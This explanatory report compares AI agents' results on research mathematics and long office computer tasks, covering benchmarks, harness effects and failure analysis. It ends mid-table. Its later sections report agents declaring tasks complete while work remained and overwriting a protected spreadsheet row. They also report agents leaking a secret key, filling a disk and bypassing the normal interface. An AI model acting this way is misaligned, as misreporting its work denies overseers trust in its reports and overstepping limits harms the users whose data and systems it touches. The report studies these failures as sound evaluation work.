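# How well AI agents do routine computer work compared with hard reasoning, and when they can work unsupervised

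## What separates a routine task from one that needs deep reasoning?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. People use agents to write software, search the web, fill in forms and prove theorems. Agents' success at these tasks does not follow the order of difficulty a human worker would expect. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, yet they often fail to finish a long office task that any competent clerk could complete. This unevenness matters most in unsupervised deployment, where no person checks the agent's actions or output before they take effect.

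A routine task, in the everyday sense, is one that an ordinary trained worker can finish with common sense and care, such as filing an expense claim. A deep-reasoning task, such as a research-level mathematics problem, is hard because it requires a long or original chain of inference.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text, and often images, into more text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop of actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call, such as running a command, or a final message for the user with no tool call, which ends the loop.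 The harness carries out any requested tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. When an agent operates a desktop computer, the tool calls are mostly clicks and keystrokes, and the results are new screenshots.

The prompt therefore grows with every step, and a few hundred tool calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) it can handle at once. Codex deals with this by compacting the history, that is, replacing it with a shorter version. This can lose details, as OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With Astra, Codex can also keep notes and search earlier parts of the work, so the information an agent can still use at step 300 depends on the harness as well as the model.

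The terms "harness" and "scaffold" don't have settled definitions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* began with a question one of its writers posted after a 2026 machine-learning conference, where everyone seemed to explain the two terms differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms. It also points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and model together, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

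### A routine task: the expense claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so testers can use it to compare agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long everyday and professional computer tasks. In one task, the user has attended an AI conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and accommodation reimbursed through a portal called ExpenseFlow. In a one-paragraph request, the user tells the agent that the receipts should be in the inbox, the bank account will confirm the charges, more material is on the desktop, and an earlier claim contains the user's personal details. A policy document is already open.

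The published record of one attempt runs to 493 steps across five applications. The agent began with the policy, which assigns an account code to each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, 10148 for subsistence) and lists the attachments a claim needs. It then went through the inbox. A receipt for four nights in Menlo Park gave a nightly rate of $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the figure to extract was the total:

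4 × 461.50 + 260.61 + 247.38 = $2,353.99

The emails didn't contain the employee number or cost centre, so the agent opened the earlier claim to find them. It filtered the bank record to travel and matched two flights and two stays against the receipts. It wrote a short program to assemble three supporting documents, filled in five expense lines, chose an approver and submitted the new claim.

The task's design adds two more difficulties. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain, so the agent has to recheck earlier entries. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent cannot resolve from the files, so it should ask the user. A second language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

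No step in this task requires more reasoning than adding up a hotel bill, but the submitted claim scored 0.76 out of 1 because there were discrepancies in the location for the daily allowance and a few images were missing from the attachments.

### What economists mean by "routine"

Labour economists use a different definition. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine otherwise, however easy people find it. They classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had attributed this kind of difficulty to the fact that "we can know more than we can tell."

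Their examples of routine work include record-keeping and calculation. They classify legal writing, medical diagnosis, and forming and testing hypotheses as nonroutine. They also include "responding to discrepancies" in this group, as part of the problem-solving work that computers make more valuable.

Processing an expense claim involves both kinds of work. Looking up the code for airfare, totalling a bill and copying a cost centre are routine in both the economist's sense and the clerk's. Judging that two documents disagree in a way that matters, and that somebody should ask the claimant about it, is nonroutine in the 2003 sense, even though clerks do it every day. Mathematics also includes both kinds, since finding a new proof is nonroutine, while checking a fully formal one is almost entirely a matter of following rules.

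The 2003 boundary also reflected which tasks programmers could write explicit rules for at the time. A language model learns from examples instead, so how the economists classified a task no longer settles whether a machine can do it. The everyday sense of "routine" is more useful for deciding what to hand to an agent, provided one remembers how much unwritten judgement such tasks involve.

### Open-world tasks and hidden state

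Part of that judgement is deciding what to conclude when the documents leave something out. In logic, the closed-world assumption treats anything not known to be true as false. A railway timetable works this way, so if it lists no train at three o'clock, there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement could be true or false. For example, the accounts department may have an objection even if there is none in the inbox.

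By extension, an open-world task is one where some relevant facts are not stated in advance and the situation can change during the work. The original idea from logic covers only the unstated facts. Open-world tasks usually involve hidden state, meaning facts that the task depends on but the instructions leave out. The agent must find these facts, remember them and keep them current. The cost centre in the old expense report is an example, because the instruction gives the location of the number but not the number itself.

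Keeping facts current can be harder than finding them. In another task from Yuan and colleagues, an accountant's purchase orders must follow budget limits and vendor rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager adds an exception for one item and later posts a correction that raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will produce a wrong form even if it applies the original rules perfectly.

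Organisations can close some of these gaps themselves by finalising the rules before work starts or requiring every fact on the form. Autor and colleagues, citing the economist Herbert Simon, argued that a well-controlled environment is a substitute for flexibility in manual work too. A factory can often automate a job that seems to need adaptive sight and touch if it controls where everything sits.

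### A deep-reasoning task: the gap between primes

Mathematics arrives with its environment already under control. Some prime numbers come in pairs that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs. Nobody has proved it on the route described here, which aims at a weaker statement: infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang proved this first, with a distance of 70 million. Later work cut the figure to 4,680, then 600, then 246, where it stayed for more than a decade. In 2026 Julia Stadlmann reached 240. OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* (2026), which credits its proof to GPT-6 Astra and describes Stadlmann's result as independent and concurrent, brought the figure down to 186. In symbols, with *pₙ* for the *n*th prime,

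lim inf (*pₙ₊₁* − *pₙ*) ≤ 186 as *n* → ∞.

In outline, the argument uses a pattern of 40 offsets, beginning 0, 2, 6, 12 and ending at 186. At each position *n* on the number line, the pattern gives the numbers *n*, *n* + 2, *n* + 6 and so on up to *n* + 186. The pattern must be admissible, meaning that for every prime, the offsets miss at least one possible remainder on division by that prime. (The offsets 0, 2, 4 are not admissible, because one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always divisible by 3.) The theorem is that every admissible pattern of 40 offsets includes at least two primes at infinitely many positions. Because this pattern spans 186, those two primes are at most 186 apart.

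The proof gives each position in a long range a weight that is zero or more. *S₁* is the sum of these weights, and *S₂* is the sum after multiplying each weight by the number of primes the pattern contains at that position. If no position had more than one prime, *S₂* could not exceed *S₁*, so showing that *S₂* > *S₁* proves that at least one position has at least two. Repeating this in ever higher ranges gives infinitely many such positions. The hard part is finding weights for which the inequality holds with only 40 offsets. Astra's proof does this by combining known estimates of how evenly primes spread among arithmetic progressions with new conditions on how certain divisors factorise, which allow a wider choice of weights.

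Solving a hard problem about primes takes a long chain of inference, parts of it new, but the problem has no hidden state. Its definitions are fixed, the results it builds on are published, and no message can arrive partway through that changes the problem.

Checking is easier too, though it still takes work. The research group Epoch AI notes that verifying a proof in ordinary mathematical prose takes a great deal of labour, whereas a program can check one written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. For the 186 theorem, OpenAI published a Lean version that explicitly assumes certain numerical bounds and some estimates derived from earlier published mathematics, so a reader knows exactly what the Lean check covers. A separate program verifies the numerical bounds. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the right one. As SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier batch of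 OpenAI results, a mathematician still has to confirm that each statement matches the open problem, though the statement for the 186 theorem is brief.

OpenAI's paper, dated 30 August 2026, gave the figure of 186. On 4 September, *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript GPT-6 Astra wrote with prompting from Romyar Sharifi, lowered it again, to 182.

### Four properties that vary separately

The expense claim and the prime-gap theorem differ in at least four properties, so comparing them is a poor way to tell which difference matters.

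Depth of inference is how long and how original a chain of reasoning the task requires. Length is how much work the task involves, regardless of difficulty, and researchers usually measure it by the time a human expert needs. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted model predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Missing context is the share of relevant information that the instructions leave out. The last property is ease of checking. A task is verifiable if a computer can check its result quickly and automatically.

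The table gives rough placements for a typical example of five tasks.

| Task | Depth of inference | Length | Missing context | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problem | High | An hour or two | None | Easy for a numerical answer, slower for a written proof |
| Booking travel | Low | Minutes to an hour | High: budget, preferences, other appointments | Easy to see that a booking exists, hard to see that it suits the traveller |
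| Reconciling invoices | Low | Hours, over many items | Moderate: disputes, credits, informal agreements | Easy for totals, slow for explanations of a mismatch |
| Debugging a program | Moderate to high | Minutes to days | Low to moderate: the code is there, its purpose may not be | Easy where good tests exist |
| Choosing a research direction | High | Days to months | High: rivals' work, resources, what is worth knowing | Very hard, and the verdict may take years |

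Solving a competition problem and choosing a research direction both require deep reasoning, but they differ sharply in the last two columns of the table. Debugging can require as much reasoning as either, but Anthropic observes that software is generally straightforward to evaluate, because the code either runs and passes its tests or doesn't. Research has no equivalent test, and experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is even comprehensive. Reconciling 2,000 invoice lines is a long task, but it doesn't require deep reasoning.

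If an agent solves the competition problem but gets the invoices wrong, the failure cannot be due to the depth of inference required, since the invoices need less of it. The cause could be the task's length, missing context or weak checking, and comparing one "hard" task with one "easy" task does not show which.

A task's placement also depends on how the request is worded. "Find me somewhere to stay near the conference" leaves out nearly all the context. A booking task in OSWorld 2.0 names both the hotel and the room, so little context is missing, but an advertisement keeps moving after the agent takes a screenshot and before it clicks. None of the four properties covers this kind of difficulty, which a person would hardly notice.

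### How tests score unfinished work

Scoring an agent starts with separating what it reports from what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader, usually a program, checks that final state. For a long task, it checks many separate requirements, or checkpoints, such as the right account code, total, and attachment.

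Testers can then add up the results in two ways. Binary completion is the share of tasks finished with every requirement met. The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that were met, whether or not the task was finished. The gap between them can be very large. Take ten expense claims with 20 equally weighted checkpoints each:

| | Checkpoints met | Partial score | Binary completion |
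|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18 of 20 on every claim | 90% | 0% |
| Agent B | 20 of 20 on nine claims, none on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If the two checkpoints agent A missed are an account code and a receipt, the finance department sends back all ten claims. Agent B leaves nine claims ready to pay and one that clearly still needs to be done.

The partial score is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether an agent failed at the first step or the last, since binary completion gives both failures a zero. Binary completion is better suited to an employer who wants finished work. The two measures can differ considerably. The best agent that Yuan and colleagues tested in mid-2026 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

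Both figures measure accuracy, the average success rate over a set of tasks. Reliability also covers how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how bad its failures are. Two agents that each complete 90% of claims correctly have the same accuracy, but if one leaves its failed claims visibly blank and the other submits them with plausible wrong amounts, only the first agent's failures are easy to tolerate when nobody is checking.

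## How do the same models score on hard reasoning and on everyday computer work?

This section compares scores within each model, because a gap between the scores of two different models may only show that one is weaker. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results on both kinds of work for Astra, its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). A dash means that OpenAI gave no figure.

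| Test | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 99.9% | 7.8% | – | – | 30.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score (long computer tasks) | 72.6% | 65.7% | – | – | 70.2% |
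| Agents' Last Exam (professional computer work) | 59.3% | 53.6% | – | 48.7% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 17.4% | 26.9% |

Every model in the table scored at least 46 percentage points lower on AutomationBench, a test from the automation company Zapier, than on FrontierMath. This gap seems to be strong evidence that agents are better at research mathematics than at office work, but how strong depends on what the tests contain and how they are scored.

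### What the reasoning tests contain

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large number, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches it. A model gets no credit for a promising attempt, and it doesn't have to prove its answer, so a correct, well-founded guess counts as much as a complete argument.

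Results outside the benchmark make it unlikely that guessing explains the scores. Besides the bound of 186 on short prime gaps, OpenAI released a second result with Astra. It concerns unusually large gaps between primes and improved a term in a bound that had stood for more than 80 years. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

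The questions in Humanity's Last Exam range from chemistry to law, and many require specialised knowledge as well as reasoning. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% by April 2026. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 65.0% is higher, but still far from full marks.

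ARC-AGI-3 requires very little prior knowledge. The agent plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens when it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games before the benchmark's launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The score compares the agent's number of actions with that baseline, so wasted actions lower the score. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels when run at its maximum reasoning effort with OpenAI's own settings.

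Most people would score well below Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline leaves out players who failed to finish a level, which is presumably part of the reason the average is that low.

These games are full of missing context, since nobody tells the agent the rules, and Astra copes with that almost perfectly. But the rules of a game stay fixed and the agent can discover all of them by playing, whereas an accounts department can change its requirements while an expense claim is in progress. ARC Prize describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

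### How the harness changed the ARC-AGI-3 score

Astra's 99.9% depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize measured both figures, but at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Its results at matching levels show the effect of the harness more clearly:

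| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness with the effort setting at "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On these games, retaining earlier work mattered more than reasoning more about the next move.

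OpenAI had found the reason in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and compact long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

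The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's models in the September table therefore aren't directly comparable. Astra's 99.9% comes from OpenAI's own harness, while Sol's 7.8% matches the score that puzzled the company in July, before it changed the settings. In the standard harness, the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

ARC Prize now reports results from a standard harness and results with the memory features a developer built for its model. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies, since every model works under the same conditions. Someone choosing an agent for office work will mostly care about the other results, which show what a model can do with its developer's memory features.

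Scores on office work also depend on the test set-up. Astra scored 69% and Sol 60% on AutomationBench as implemented by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. OpenAI's figures were 41.4% and 18.1%. The lead of Astra, the newer model, is therefore 9 points in Artificial Analysis's results and 23 in OpenAI's. Astra also seems to complete most business workflows in the first set of results but fewer than half in the second, so any claim about the share of office work it can do needs to name the implementation as well as the benchmark.

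### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Even with a fixed harness, a percentage point on one test is worth nothing in particular on another. Timothy Lee makes this point about two general-knowledge exams: everyone agrees that one is harder, but there is no obvious way to say by how much. The change from Sol to Astra shows the problem across different fields:

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench (OpenAI's figures) |
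|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 83.0% to 97.6% | 18.1% to 41.4% |
| Gain in percentage points | 14.6 | 23.3 |
| Score multiplied by | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Share of the remaining shortfall removed | 86% | 28% |

Office work improved faster by the calculations in the second and third rows, but mathematics improved much faster by the one in the last row. All of these calculations are correct, and the scores alone are no basis for choosing between them.

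The two benchmarks also score unfinished work differently. FrontierMath marks each answer right or wrong, but the 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes credit for partly completed tasks. The share of tasks fully completed would be the proper comparison with the mathematics score, and for the best agent in Yuan and colleagues' tests it was less than half the partial-credit score. This row of the table therefore makes office work look better than it would if both benchmarks were scored the same way. OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Yuan and colleagues' results, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark, restricted to tasks that work without internet access.

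A low score on a recent office test, however, may reflect the age of the test as much as the difficulty of the work. Developers want benchmarks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. New benchmarks therefore tend to start with low scores, whatever their subject. Lee traces how scores then rise using MMLU, an older exam covering subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and AI companies have since stopped reporting it. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. Astra all but completed ARC-AGI-3 only about six months after its release, which the software developer Simon Willison dates to March 2026.

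But Epoch AI also needed problems that models would fail, and it had to collect research-level mathematics to get them, whereas testers of office work could use expense claims and purchase orders. This difference is better evidence of uneven ability than the 56 points between Astra's scores on FrontierMath and AutomationBench, because it doesn't depend on comparing percentages from two different tests.

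The comparison depends on ordinary workers being able to do the office tasks, but most of these comparisons lack a score for people working under the same conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is unusual in having one. An ordinary person would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, and no single person has the expertise for the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. An office test needs a figure for how often a trained clerk gets everything right with the same files, applications and instructions. A score of 41% would be poor if clerks completed 95% of the tasks, but close to normal human work if they completed 45% because the instructions were obscure or the grader too strict.

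### Do better mathematicians make better clerks?

Models' rankings can be compared across tests without a common unit. Astra leads the September table on FrontierMath, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. Three other models have scores on all three tests. From highest to lowest, their order on FrontierMath is Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. That order is reversed on both Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench.

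This is thin evidence, because three models will fall into reverse order by chance one time in six, and Sol and Fable 5 are less than a point apart on AutomationBench. The two Fable models are a cleaner comparison, because they tie at 87.8% on FrontierMath, but Fable 5.1 scores 31.4% on AutomationBench and Fable 5 scores 17.4%. Whatever Anthropic changed between the two versions raised the score on business workflows but not on mathematics.

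The next generation showed a similar split. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 made large gains over the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and minimal gains on others. Opus 5.5 kept a small lead on two tests of professional work in which a judge assesses the finished product. Mowshowitz doesn't expect users to find Fable 5.2 appreciably better for most everyday purposes. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which presents Astra as the model for "your hardest projects" and Sol as the one for "everyday work".

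This may be because everyday work needs so little reasoning that the cheaper model already does it well, or because the remaining failures have causes that extra reasoning doesn't fix. The second explanation fits the office test scores better, since they are well below full marks, though a company's choice of product range also reflects price and speed.

### Evidence against a simple gap

Current models still get many hard questions wrong. Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and trails all three Claude models on that exam, though it leads them on FrontierMath. Its scores on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam are both higher than 57.2%. Faulty questions could account for some of the shortfall, as they did with MMLU, but the score is too low to say that Astra has mastered hard questions in general.

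Agents do even worse on expert work that lacks a neat final answer. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and materials science. The best model scored 12%. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money and left out others, such as insurance and government. The score is far below Astra's on AutomationBench, so comparing only these two tests would suggest that agents are better at routine work than at expert work.

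Office scores are also rising quickly. OpenAI's AutomationBench figure more than doubled from Sol to Astra. Artificial Analysis measured a smaller gain, but still a considerable one for a single change of model. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored about seven points higher than Sol and cut the simulated time per task from roughly 75 minutes to 40. Progress within office work was uneven. On a separate Artificial Analysis test of long assignments, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

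The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, offers another check on the size of the gap. Jaeho Lee breaks the index down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At launch, Astra scored 166 overall, a record 170 in mathematics, and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 167. According to Epoch AI, the best overall score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the field scales are comparable with the overall one, the six-point difference between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores amounts to about five months of progress.

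That lag is modest, but it is between two fields in which programs can check much of the output, so it doesn't show how far behind models are on messier kinds of work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models, including the two then at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees.

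### Mollick's "jagged" description

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, calls this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that definition. He is interested in the nature of the remaining gaps because he no longer attributes them to simple errors or invented facts.

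Mollick gave Fable several large jobs with very short instructions. One was to reconstruct the poet W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Fable researched the course, designed a website covering its 35 major works and had other agents check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When asked to explain why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

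In another trial, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about public works projects before they go out to tender, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Such a plan from a team of his MBA students would have impressed him. He stopped before the business began operating, partly because he worried that it would charge customers for a poor service.

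These are one person's trials of a prerelease model, on jobs he picked himself, and Mollick says he can't always tell whether a disappointing result reflects the model's weakness, his own vague instructions or a difference in taste. Still, they add to the scores by showing that Fable did well at the parts that would be hardest for most people, such as the scholarship and the programming, but worse at noticing when a technically correct result wasn't what anybody wanted. Both routine and expert work call for that kind of judgement. The business trial also ended before the routine work with customers, invoices and complaints began, so it didn't test whether Fable could have kept up that work.

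### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test would run the same model in the same harness, at the same effort setting, on both kinds of work. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort setting, but a business normally has to pick a setting before it knows the result. The fairer test would also score every task as either completed or not. It would draw its office tasks from real workplace records before anyone knew which ones models fail, and have the people who normally do such work attempt them under the same conditions.

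The two sets of tasks should also take people about the same length of time. Otherwise, a gap in scores caused by task length could be mistaken for one caused by the type of task. The evaluation organisation METR already times programmers on software tasks, which gives scores a common unit in hours. The method gets expensive and imprecise at the top end. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Timothy Lee also points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs involve other people's work and goals that change along the way.

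Even if the sets were matched, a theorem and an expense claim would still differ in several ways. The most informative test would use only expense claims and change one property at a time. One group of runs would get every fact in the request, and another would have to find the same facts in the inbox and the old claim. A third could do the same search with a policy change halfway through. All three would use the same model, arithmetic and form, so any drop in completed claims would come from having to find the facts or from the policy change.

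## How much long office and computer work do agents finish?

Agents now finish most short computer tasks. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, and its partners released the *OSWorld* benchmark in April 2024, with 369 small jobs on a real desktop. People completed 72.36% of them and the best model completed 12.24%. Models failed mainly because they misjudged where to click and didn't know how the software worked. In July 2025 the lab fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and presented the repaired version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*.

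Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified by June 2026. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a vendor's copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent at 90.2%. The human figure predates the repairs to the tasks, so these scores don't prove that agents outperform people. Still, scores have little room left to rise. The test also covers only short tasks, and the median one takes a person about two minutes.

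### How OSWorld 2.0 tests longer work

OSWorld 2.0, the source of the ExpenseFlow claim, has 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld, and seven in ten take more than an hour. Each workflow has 27 checkpoints on average. A language model judges some points that a program can't check, such as whether an email suits its context, and these make up 11.5% of the total score.

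Live websites change their layout, block bots and can't be reset, so the lab runs 31 websites of its own, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Every agent starts from the same data, and the scoring program can read exactly what the agent changed. Most of the sites have invented names so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't then open the real Gmail.

Because the testers run the websites, they can also send messages partway through a job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user, and the agent can ask it for missing information. In one visa application, a financial certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000, so the agent should stop and request a new certificate. Claude Opus 4.7 did so, while weaker agents submitted the incomplete application. But only 10 of the 108 tasks change partway through, and only six require the agent to ask the user a question, so the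 overall score mostly measures work with fixed requirements.

A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, then drafted workflows from online discussions and their own work experience. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but were too expensive to use widely. Two annotators completed each task from start to finish, which shows that people can do the tasks but not how often they succeed.

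### The first results, June 2026

Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 500 steps per task. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is the average spending per finished task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
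| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

For a typical task of 1.6 hours, $351 is equivalent to paying a person about $220 an hour. MiniMax M3 costs less, but it finishes only five of every 100 tasks, and none of these costs include the time someone would spend finding those five.

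GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about the same partial progress, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. GPT-5.5 produced only a quarter as many tokens. Allowing more steps helped only up to a point. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 4.6% with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500.

Completion also fell as tasks got longer. Yuan and colleagues sorted the tasks by the time two annotators expected a person to need, and published completion rates for four models:

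| Expected human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row come from only 17 tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of completing each task would finish none about 42% of the time, so a zero doesn't mean the work was impossible. Opus 4.8, the best model in June, isn't in this breakdown.

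Agents also struggled with many short tasks. Of the workflows that should take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that their average partial score on each was below 30%. Some of these tasks require clicking on something that moves or checking that an edited video looks right. These are easy for a person, but an agent working from occasional screenshots can't do them reliably.

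### How the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues found that agents could usually operate the software and write code. They attribute many failures to four kinds of hidden-state problem: inferring facts that the instructions leave out, keeping track of many items, deciding which of two conflicting sources to believe, and noticing changes partway through a task. They read the runs of three models and recorded whether the agent handled each difficulty, failed because of it or never reached it.

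The raw scores don't show this pattern. GPT-5.5 completed 20.5% of tasks with conflicting sources and three of the ten tasks that changed partway through, both above its overall rate of 13%. It did worse on editing images, audio and video (6.7%) and on following tutorials (9.1%). Scores by category can mislead, because one task can belong to several categories and fail for a reason unrelated to any of them. The evidence that hidden state is the main obstacle is therefore the researchers' judgement of why individual runs failed.

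One example is the purchase-order task, in which a manager keeps changing the rules in a team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left that row alone but missed an approval that arrived late. Either mistake would have caused the form to be sent back.

Agents also spend few of their steps fixing errors. The researchers classified the agents' activity in blocks of five steps. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them together took up less than 7% of activity for the models they describe in detail, and verification took up another 9.8% on average. GPT-5.5 ran out of steps or time in one of its 108 runs, but in 83% of them it stopped or declared the task complete while important work or checks remained, as did Opus 4.7 in 80% of its runs. GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels, and people then verified them.

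Yuan and colleagues conclude that more monitoring and self-repair should bring large gains. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. An agent can only repair mistakes it detects, so telling it to spend more steps on repairs might not help if it hasn't detected any.

### Harmful side effects

An agent can also complete a task and do damage along the way. For some tasks, the benchmark includes separate safety checks for problems such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and weakened security settings. These checks don't affect the main score. In one run, an agent uploaded a software project to a shared repository with a secret access key in one of its files. In another, the computer had 398 MB of free space and the agent downloaded 372 MB of audio, filling the disk.

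Yuan and colleagues also counted how often agents went around the normal interface in the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
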